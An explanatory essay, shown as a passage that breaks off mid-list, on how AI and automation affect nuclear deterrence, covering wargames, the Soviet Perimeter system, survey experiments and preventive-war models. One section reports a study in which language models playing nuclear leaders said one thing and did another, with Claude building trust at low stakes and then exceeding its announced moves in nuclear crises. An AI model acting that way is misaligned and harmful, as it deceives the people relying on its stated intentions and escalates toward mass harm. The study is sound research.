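- China launched a large missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew after suffering casualties.

Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. She said "It was a different game" once people had died. In the wargame, China's attacks on uncrewed targets may have looked safe because they killed nobody, but they led the other side to sink a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg had likewise warned that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response than a single loss.

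RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. The American and Japanese side was closer to this arrangement. China left more decisions to machines and exposed more people to attack, which made escalation more likely but also let China choose when to escalate. A state that uses machines to keep a crisis under control may therefore end up reacting to a rival that takes more risks.

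The speed of the autonomous systems also caused escalation that players had not intended. RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. It also found that allies may not see the switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment, which counts somewhat against Leys's fear about Korea. These findings come from one exploratory game, and different players might have chosen differently.

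### Do robots make governments readier to fight?

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, a doctoral dissertation that RAND published in July 2026, used game theory to model two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving a state's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is certain, but each would make America's competitors slightly more willing to attack the third country.

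The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its chance of winning and to reduce the cost of mobilising. Suppose a successful defence of the third country is worth 5 to the United States, which has a 60% chance of success. If fighting costs 1 and mobilising costs 3, the expected value of intervening is −1, so the United States does not intervene. If mobilising costs only 1, the expected value is +1, and a rival should expect American forces to arrive. Sterbenz and Trager's warning about low-cost deployments still applies, because the arrival of those forces would reveal less about how much the United States was willing to lose.

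The dissertation also tested whether using robotic weapons would make the Russian public more supportive of a military intervention. It found no significant effect, and moral arguments influenced support the most. This is weak evidence against the idea that people are more willing to support a war when machines do the fighting, since the test covered only one scenario in one country. Russia's leaders also depend less on public approval than elected leaders do, so they might be more willing to use such weapons whatever the public thinks.

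## Does handing a decision to a machine make a threat more credible?

Handing a nuclear launch decision to a machine makes a threat somewhat more credible to members of the public who accept that the machine is on. A rival government would be much harder to convince that it is on, because a state that claims to have given up control may secretly have kept it.

### A launch without a final decision

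A leader who threatens a suicidal war can reconsider at the last moment, and rivals know this. Public threats, missiles on high alert and launch authority for junior officers all raise the danger of war, but somebody still has to choose to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that automation can remove that choice. A program that launches a missile when radar detects enemy aircraft will do so however terrible the retaliation, unless its designers wrote in an exception.

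Handing a decision to a machine ties a leader's hands, much like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Unlike a leader who has only made a public threat, one who has truly given up the decision can't back down. But people still have to design the machine, switch it on and leave any override alone.

Automation could also guarantee retaliation after an attack that kills everyone with the authority to order it. A rival may believe that the leaders would want to retaliate but doubt that they would live long enough to give the order. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose.

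### The Soviet Perimeter system

From Leonid Brezhnev's time onwards, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles could kill them within minutes, as the journalist David Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*. Their answer was Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, which went on combat duty in 1985. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it:

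1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station part of the code that unlocks the missiles. The station can then act without further orders.
2. Instruments check whether the station has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station puts together a launch order and transmits it to sites as far as 600 miles away.
4. Rockets at those sites launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, sending the order to the missiles below. Those missiles can fire without any action by their own crews.

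The Soviet Union tested this on 13 November 1984. The radio station sent a launch command to a communications rocket, which then sent one to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan.

Accounts differ on how much people had to do after the general staff activated the system. According to Blair, a small team carried out some mechanical steps and the rest was automatic. Hoffman wrote in West Hawaii Today (2012) that a handful of duty officers in buried concrete bunkers would have decided whether to retaliate. He called them a "human firewall" in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. Some think these officers would have deliberated, while others think they would have followed their training and launched.

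Soviet engineers designed a version without the officers. Viktor Surikov, who worked on it, described it in a 1993 interview in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. If the leadership was dead or cut off, sensors for tremors, light and radiation would have launched the command rockets. Surikov's institute director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on a general's advice. In an interview quoted by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman said that even the Soviets thought leaving this decision to computers was too risky.

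Surikov's story fits Hoffman's account better than Blair's, and he had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design. But the record of what he said comes from the interviewer's notes, and specialists still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

The United States addressed the same fear by less technical means. Blair writes that it authorized military commanders to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

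### What secrecy did to Perimeter

The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter, and the American public learned of it only from Blair's article. Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had got the system working, told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity", because Perimeter could deter only an adversary that knew about it. American planners who didn't know about it would have had no reason to stop hoping they could prevent retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership.

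Perimeter may have had another use, even if the Americans did not know about it. Hoffman told ABC News that its purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing Soviet leaders, not to deter the United States. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet officials doubted their forces could absorb an American attack and still respond effectively, so they favoured striking first. A leader who trusted Perimeter could wait to see whether a warning was false.

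### Three experiments on a Russian threat

Schwartz and Horowitz studied a different use of automation, in which a leader who is alive and in command threatens nuclear war to get his way. Their three survey experiments used the same scenario. It is 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

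In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, an artificial intelligence system would make it, launching automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support British forces helping to cross it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

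In September 2023, 800 UK citizens each read one version. In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 citizens, but left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024, 117 UK MPs read both versions in random order, again without those sentences. The table shows the effect of automation in each study. The exact percentages for MPs come from an earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025).

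| Measure | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens, softer wording | 117 MPs, softer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

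In the first study, automation nearly doubled the share of citizens who strongly opposed crossing the line, from 10.9% to 20%. But between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz think this was partly because Britain has promised to defend Estonia, and partly because some people thought Russia was bluffing.

They had also expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening and favour higher military spending, which would be a disadvantage for Russia. Automation had no significant effect on either, perhaps because a nuclear threat of any kind had already pushed both close to their maximum.

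Among the MPs, 9 points is a net change of about ten people, and their average answer moved by only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. Making the threat explicit had a bigger effect in the draft, where an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control moved the average by 0.39 compared with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons.

MPs became less willing to cross the line even though they did not think nuclear use any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two possible explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The first is that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the machine, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The formula for acceptable risk uses only the average chance of disaster, so this extra uncertainty would matter only to an MP who departed from it, for example to avoid the worst outcome. The second is that an unprecedented automated threat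 would make a retreat easier to justify to voters. If so, the machine works partly by giving the target an excuse to back down.

### Could a rival tell that the machine is on?

To compare both threats in a strong form, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) told participants in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. Real agencies might not be able to confirm this, because a government can't see what program a rival's computers are running the way a driver can see a steering wheel fly out of the other car's window. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state is very unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it.

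A demonstration would make the threat only a little more credible. American intelligence tracked both launches in the 1984 Perimeter test, but neither seemed unusual. Even an announced test would show only that the machine could launch a missile. The owner could still disconnect the machine afterwards or build in a secret override.

An override lets the owner stop a mistaken launch. But a rival that suspects an override exists will expect the leader to use it at the last moment, which brings back the doubt that automation was supposed to remove. The second experiment, whose wording left room for an override, found no significant effect on willingness to back down, unlike the first, though the difference between the two may be due to chance. Sawada and colleagues' idea of letting an algorithm carry out a signalling rule would raise the same suspicion.

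Akhromeev's decision gives rivals another reason to doubt a government that says it has automated its response to a few aircraft over Estonia. He refused to let a machine retaliate by itself even if nuclear weapons had already exploded on Soviet soil. The government would be claiming to have accepted a much greater loss of control than the one he rejected.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a rival doesn't have to be certain that the machine is on. Suppose the rival values helping its ally at 10 and would lose 90 in a nuclear war, so it will accept a risk of war of up to 10%. It thinks a human leader would launch 5% of the time and a machine 95% of the time. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine is on, the overall risk is 14%, so it backs down.

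But if so little belief is enough to deter a rival, a state without a machine has an incentive to claim it has one. A rival that understands this might think only one such claim in 50 is true, in which case it would put the risk at 6.8% and go ahead.

Schwartz and Horowitz think that rivals would take a claim to have handed a decision to a machine more seriously from a leader who was losing a war or who distrusted his own officers. Spies or intercepted messages might also support the claim.

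### When the machine makes a mistake

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. An automated system like the one in the experiments would have had nobody to make that judgment. Because it would respond to a warning alone, it would also be easier to set off by mistake than Perimeter, which checked for actual nuclear explosions and a break in communications.

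Suppose that early-warning systems have a 1% chance of a false alarm on each day of a crisis. Over 30 days, a machine that launches at every alarm has a 26% chance of starting a war by mistake. If officers review each alarm first and catch nine out of ten false ones, the chance is about 3%.

Officers sometimes miss errors and sometimes introduce them. *Out of the Loop* describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective information that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. Modern systems that learn from data would also have almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so their designers would have to use simulations.

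The danger of an accident can make a threat more effective. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on this danger, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of a malfunction might encourage the target to back down. But their participants were estimating the chance of an accident even if NATO held back, so backing down removes that danger only if Russia then switches the machine off.

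Suppose the same rival faces a 12% risk of nuclear war if it crosses the line. Crossing is then worth −2 on average. If backing down is completely safe, it is worth 0, so the rival backs down. But if the machine stays on and leaves a 5% risk of an accident, backing down is worth −4.5, and the rival does better by crossing. An unreliable machine can therefore weaken a threat as well as cause the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

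### Who has most reason to automate?

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states confident in their second-strike capability have less reason to automate in dangerous ways. A government that expects its submarines to survive an attack can take time to decide, but one that fears losing its leaders and missiles in the first hour may accept a less reliable system because it is faster. Horowitz therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate this way than the United States. He expects the same of Russia, which may rely on its nuclear weapons earlier in a war because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. He cautions that it is too early for evidence to settle the matter.

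A state's opinion of its own AI matters too. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest early on, when people are more enthusiastic about a technology than its abilities justify. Armed forces may then deploy a system before engineers have fixed its faults, and operators may trust it too much. Later, after some accidents, operators may trust it too little and ignore it when it correctly identifies an alarm as false.

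The argument about second-strike capability fits the origins of Perimeter well, given Surikov's account of Soviet doubts. It explains much less about the Estonian scenario, in which Russia uses automation to keep conquered territory. A secure arsenal would not remove that motive, and Schwartz and Horowitz claim only that it would reduce the temptation to automate for defence.

A government can also misjudge whether its weapons would survive an attack. Horowitz doubts that AI will soon make submarines and mobile missile launchers easy to destroy, partly because a launcher can move before a strike arrives. But a government that believed a rival's AI could find its launchers might still automate its retaliation.

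### Promises to keep humans in control

The United States, the United Kingdom, France and China have all made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024, and speakers on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as they knew, President Trump had not rescinded the agreement. An American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Russia had made no such pledge when Schwartz and Horowitz published their study in January 2026.

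The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that these commitments lack agreed definitions and ways of holding states to account. Even if Perimeter's officers only carry out a few mechanical steps, Russia could say that the system keeps a human in the loop.

Schwartz and Horowitz favour a binding treaty against automated launch, which each member would also write into its own law. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

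## How do decision-makers act when a rival's AI is unknown?

In the one war game that tested this directly, players who did not know how much AI a rival used saw no greater risk of nuclear war than players who knew, but they hit back harder once heavy conventional fighting began. That game was small, and a much larger one about cyberattacks suggests that confidence in one's own technology can be more dangerous than doubt about a rival's.

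### Two predictions

One prediction is that uncertainty about AI makes states probe and escalate. A government that can't rule out that a rival's AI will find its missile launchers may put its forces on alert, or even strike before it loses them. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017, Geist and Lohn (2018) argued that a system for tracking launchers only has to look capable to be destabilising, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. At the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts thought AI could track a rival's launchers, but another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the rival could fool it.

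The other prediction is that uncertainty makes states cautious. Edward Geist argued for this in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Lonergan summarises it, AI may work as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception easier and so allows nuclear deterrence to hold. A state that wants to disarm its rival has to find nearly every launcher. Suppose the rival has 40, and the state's AI has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 40 is about 13%, and on average two go undetected. If decoys reduce the chance of finding each launcher to 85%, the chance of finding them all falls below 0.2%, and on average six go undetected.

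Geist doubts that more sensors would solve the attacker's problem. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains Geist's two reasons. First, the data may be false, and the attacker needs a theory of which data to ignore, which the data can't supply. Second, the attacker has to fit each new piece of data together with all the rest, so the computing needed can grow faster than the computing available. Lin adds that this second problem is certain only in the worst case, and an approximate answer may sometimes be good enough. But the defender also knows its own launchers better than the attacker does, and can test decoys and jamming against a simulated attack before it uses them.

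Geist has therefore contributed to both sides of the dispute, but his arguments concern different doubts. A state has a reason to hold back if it doubts that it can find its rival's missiles, but it may feel pressure to act if it doubts that its own are safe. The same deception could cause both doubts. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Insight Turkey's review of the book, describes techniques such as faked images, false radar signals and objects designed to confuse image-recognition software. A state might use these only to hide its launchers, but a rival that saw the false signals could mistake them for preparations to attack.

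Horowitz thinks both predictions could be right at different times, as people move from overrating AI to distrusting it. Early on, leaders may take chances in a crisis because they think AI surveillance gives them an advantage. His case for caution mostly concerns how states will treat their own AI, since leaders want weapons that work and want to control escalation themselves. Researchers have a similar dispute about cyberattacks. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a 2026 article in the Texas National Security Review, calls that field "rife with contradictory suppositions".

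### The CSIS games

*Algorithmic Stability* reports two games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran in early 2023 to test how not knowing a rival's AI affects decisions. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Green and Purple could each retaliate after a nuclear attack.

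CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups whose briefings differed only in one intelligence estimate. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, and that the two sides were balanced. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how Purple used it. The players did not know that Purple's moves followed a script that escalated in every round whatever they did.

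In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, covering diplomacy, information, military moves and economic pressure. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked both Orange and Green with conventional weapons, hitting Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. In the second and third rounds, the players chose a military response and which part of Purple's military network it should affect.

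| What CSIS compared | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy, round 1 | Mixed diplomacy with other tools | Mixed diplomacy with other tools | No |
| Average strength of signals, round 1 | Similar | Similar | No |
| Preferred target | Systems that process data and make decisions | Weapons | No |
| Perceived nuclear risk, rounds 2 and 3 | Similar | Similar | No |
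| Military response, round 3 | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still conventional | Yes |

In the first round, the two groups sent different kinds of signal, which the averages don't show. CSIS graded each response from 1 (mildest) to 6 (strongest). Players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to notice weak signals, and they chose level 1 ten times, against four times in the other group. Players who didn't know chose level 3 for 60% of their responses (23), compared with 36% (14) in the group that knew. CSIS interpreted this as probing to see how Purple would react.

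The players' discussions may explain their choices. Those who didn't know about Purple's AI worried that it might misread their surveillance flights, but most thought the flights were worth the risk. They also sought more diplomatic contact and thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's AI. By the third round, some argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard enough to make the other side stop. The players who knew about Purple's AI tried to leave Purple a way out, and thought of their moves as messages to its software as well as its leaders.

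### How much do 29 players show?

These results weakly support the first prediction. CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups, and only the stronger response in the third round was statistically significant by the usual test. If knowledge of AI made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance of at least one significant result among six.

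The difference in mid-level signals is also less solid than it looks. The percentages imply about 39 choices in each group, or three each from about 13 players, so they seem to leave out a few of the 29 players. If every choice were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But one player's three choices are not independent of each other, and players in the same room discussed the crisis, so one persuasive person could have influenced many choices. The groups could also have differed at any of six levels, which makes a chance gap at one of them, such as level 3, more likely.

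A small sample can also hide real effects. If four of 14 players in one group and nine of 15 in the other had ordered a strike, the difference (29% against 60%) would still not be statistically significant. The games therefore show only that any effect of knowledge of AI on strategy, targeting or perceived nuclear risk was too small to detect with 29 players, not that no effect exists.

One advantage of the script was that both groups faced the same opponent. But nothing the players did could calm Purple or provoke it further, so the games cannot show whether probing leads to war. Players who tried restraint in the first round saw Purple attack anyway, which may have pushed everyone towards force by the third.

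The most important limit is that the games varied what players knew about Purple's AI, not how strong it was. CSIS concluded that the balance of AI capabilities did not affect how the players managed the crisis, and that AI "does not pose risks on its own". The design can't support either claim, because no group faced a rival it knew was far ahead or far behind. One group knew the two sides were level, and the other may have imagined Purple was ahead. If so, fear of a superior rival might explain its harder response in the third round, and a group that knew Purple was superior might have responded just as hard. CSIS recommended that future games test more levels of AI, including none.

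The finding is also compatible with the models in which disclosure makes an AI race more dangerous, because those models are about skipping safety tests rather than decisions in a crisis.

### A larger game about cyberattacks

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested similar predictions in a game with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it from 2018 to 2020 at American universities and military colleges, in Thailand, Norway and Argentina, and online. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took the region over. In the second, which only 97 teams played, the neighbour invaded the rest of the country and considered using nuclear weapons first.

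The teams differed in two respects. Some had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour had a similar weapon against them. Schneider and her co-authors randomly gave each team one of these, both or neither, and tested three hypotheses:

- Uncertainty about a vulnerability makes teams afraid, so they use nuclear weapons early or loosen control over them.
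- The same uncertainty makes teams hold back.
- Misplaced certainty about an exploit makes teams attack.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, judging by the percentages, about eight of the 97 teams did, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, the chance that all these teams would fall in the two groups with an exploit would be less than 1 in 100.

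Many teams with exploits used them to support counterforce, which means attacking a rival's nuclear forces before they can launch. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce, and 39 of those plans relied on a cyberattack, including 19 that combined it with other attacks such as air strikes. One team planned to disable the neighbour's command network, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, and then force it to surrender.

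Vulnerability had nearly the opposite effect. In the first scenario, 60% of players whose team had only a vulnerability said it had made them more reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work. A state that fears attack also has another reason not to strike first, which is that striking makes its own losses certain. Suppose it would lose 90 if its rival attacked first, 60 if it struck first, and nothing if neither attacked. Striking first is then worthwhile only if it thinks the rival is more than 67% likely to attack.

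But fear led some teams to loosen control over their weapons. Many teams with a vulnerability planned to automate nuclear launch or to let lower-ranking commanders order it. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbour had attacked only the command network, and planned to tell the neighbour so. These plans resembled the Soviet Perimeter system, whose designers also accepted a greater risk of accident to make sure they could retaliate.

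The results fit the third hypothesis best, though "misplaced certainty" may be too strong for teams that used an exploit. They had been told it would probably work, so they were right to expect it to. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. In the second scenario, just over 30% of them included an attack on the neighbour's nuclear command network in their plans, although nothing in their briefing suggested they could carry it out.

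The game was also limited to one move per scenario, with no opponent to respond. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapons more powerful than real ones are likely to be, so that nobody could attribute a finding of no effect to a weak weapon. The game therefore shows what people might do if they believed in such a weapon, but probably exaggerates how often they would have one.

### What can a cyber vulnerability tell us about AI?

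A rival's AI, like a hidden flaw in a command network, is hard to observe from outside, and in both cases a state that reveals its advantage may lose it. Lonergan recommends that researchers studying AI and deterrence start from what they know about cyberspace, where deception and secrecy cause similar problems.

The finding about exploits probably carries over best. A government that believes its AI can find a rival's launchers is much like a team with an exploit. It thinks it can limit the damage from a nuclear war, and may be tempted to try. If it also expects the rival to find a countermeasure soon, it has a reason to hurry. Geist's argument for caution depends on attackers noticing how much could go wrong, and the teams that invented a cyberattack for themselves did not seem to notice.

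The finding about vulnerability is less likely to apply to AI. A state whose launch orders might not get through has little to gain from ordering a launch. But a state that fears a rival's AI is about to locate its missiles can still launch them, and it might feel that it has to use them or lose them. The cyber game did not test that fear. Its players also knew the danger, because they had an intelligence report describing the neighbour's weapon and its probable success. In this respect, the teams with a vulnerability were more like the CSIS players who knew about Purple's AI than like those who didn't.

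A cyber vulnerability threatens one thing, whereas AI can improve a rival's drones, targeting, planning and intelligence at once. A government that doesn't know what a rival's AI can do may not know which of these to worry about. The CSIS players had to think about AI across a whole military network, but we can't tell from the report which uses worried them most.

On this evidence, uncertainty about a rival's AI seems more likely to lead to probing and harder conventional fighting than to a nuclear first strike. That fighting could still escalate to nuclear war. Neither game supports the idea that uncertainty calms a crisis overall. The cyber game does suggest that a state can make its rival more cautious by causing the rival to doubt its own weapons, as Geist predicted, but the rival may respond by automating those weapons.

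### When language models play the leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose a move that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more aggressive one, and told only the side that had made the move that this was an accident.

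This design lets researchers compare what a player says with what it does, which they can rarely do for real governments. The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but went beyond them in most turns once the crisis became nuclear. Its opponent could therefore learn to trust it at low stakes and then be misled in the nuclear crisis. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time, whatever the stakes, so opponents could not learn when to trust it.

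The models often predicted each other well, but some of their worst errors came from relying on a rival's record. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against another model. When it faced defeat by a fixed deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75% of its games. In one of these games, it had built up a record of threatening more than it carried out. On what proved to be the last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing that record and its own nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, and the simulation's accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war.

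Like Hitler in 1939, Gemini took past restraint as evidence of weak resolve. This mistake shows that a state can know its rival's capability and still misjudge what the rival will do. But Payne's games provide little evidence about how states act when a rival's AI is unknown, because the uncertainty was mostly about the other side's intentions.

These simulations also aren't evidence of how human leaders behave. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing, whereas Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, but only 9% of the human teams in the cyber game's second scenario used any nuclear weapons. The two games had different rules, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. A model also has no family or voters to lose, and it was trained on books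 about nuclear strategy, so a move that looks like Schelling's logic may only repeat what those books say. Payne himself argues that such simulations are useful only if researchers check them against what they know about human reasoning.

The results may not even hold for language models in general. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports on a similar crisis game in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether the difference from Payne's results came from letting the models set their own goals or from not giving them a fixed list of moves. In their games about the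 Napoleonic Wars, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier, which suggests it was reproducing the historical record.

Repeating a game thousands of times would not fix this, because the same model would have the same bias in every run. If governments began to take advice from language models in a crisis, the models' behaviour would matter for its own sake. A state would then have to guess which model its rival was consulting, and League and Dawson suggest that knowing this might help it predict the rival's decisions.

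## Could belief in a coming AI breakthrough provoke an attack?

A government could attack because it believes that AI is about to make a rival much stronger, even if the belief is wrong. Analysts at RAND think such a war is unlikely. The danger is greatest when a government fears for its survival, because a smaller loss would rarely justify war with a nuclear power.

### Why a rising state's promises fail

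Preventive war is an attack that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell showed how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know all the facts, because a rising state cannot guarantee that it will not use its future power.

Suppose a rising state and a declining one are disputing a prize worth 1. If the declining state fights now, it has an even chance of winning the whole prize but loses 0.2 to the war either way, so fighting is worth 0.3. It believes its rival's AI will soon leave it with only 0.2, so attacking looks better than waiting.

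A deal could leave both sides better off than war. If the rising state would also lose 0.2 by fighting, war is worth 0.3 to each side, and both would prefer a permanent split of 0.4 and 0.6. But once the rising state has its AI, it can demand 0.8, and nobody can make it keep to the split. The declining state attacks because it expects this.

If the AI would really have left the declining state with 0.4, the attack is a mistake that costs it 0.1. Usually it won't know which figure is right. If it puts the chance of the worse outcome at *p*, waiting is worth

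0.2*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 − 0.2*p*.

This is less than 0.3 when *p* is above 50%, so the declining state attacks once it thinks the worse outcome is more likely than not.

Leaders have considered attacking rivals to stop them from becoming nuclear powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built large arsenals.

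### When the rival can retaliate

The example so far leaves out the risk of nuclear war. In earlier examples, the loss from a nuclear war was nine times the value of the prize, or 9 here. If attacking carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, its value falls from 0.3 to about −0.17. A state should then wait even if it is sure that waiting will leave it with 0.2.

A state that fears for its survival may still attack. Suppose it counts its own destruction as a loss of 9 too, and otherwise expects to keep 0.2. Attacking becomes the better choice once it sees more than about a 4% chance that its rival will use AI to destroy it.

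Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for RAND in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They found that the probability of preventive war was low in absolute terms, and that a state was more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. One likely reason for the second finding is that a state with AGI knows what it would lose, whereas a state that is behind would risk war over a technology that might never work.

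According to the newsletter Import AI, the RAND analysts think an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting advantage to whoever gets it first. Experts who think AGI will be that powerful therefore face a dilemma, because convincing leaders of it could make an attack more tempting.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND's Karl Mueller advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. He concedes that AI companies, which need to attract investors, shape beliefs about AGI's military potential more than the American government does. He also notes that China may not want to attack at all. It might prefer to let American companies make the breakthrough and then put the technology to better use, in which case it would want to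 spy on their laboratories rather than destroy them.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

In the same volume, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state escape nuclear retaliation. Like Geist, he doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, and he adds that nobody could rehearse one under real conditions. The target could also cut its command networks off from outside computers, or smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country in advance.

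North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that fell behind in AI could still protect what it cared about most. In the example, its future would be closer to 0.4 than to 0.2. He concludes that fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a preventive attack.

His argument can prevent an attack only if leaders believe it, and they have to judge technology that doesn't exist yet. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI has made research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment, the sensors would have improved as much as they ordinarily would in a century. A government can't replace a submarine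 fleet in a few years, so it has to decide early whether to believe such a forecast. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told the OpenAI researchers that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

Fearon doubts that a leader who thought AI had improved the odds of a disarming strike would plan one in peacetime. He sees more danger in a crisis, when each side may strike because it fears the other is about to. A false belief could start this process. If a government wrongly thinks a rival's AI can find its submarines, it may put its other nuclear forces on high alert. The rival, which knows it can't find the submarines, may see no innocent reason for the alert and prepare to strike first.

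### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state could take increasingly drastic steps against a rival's project:

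1. It spies on the developers.
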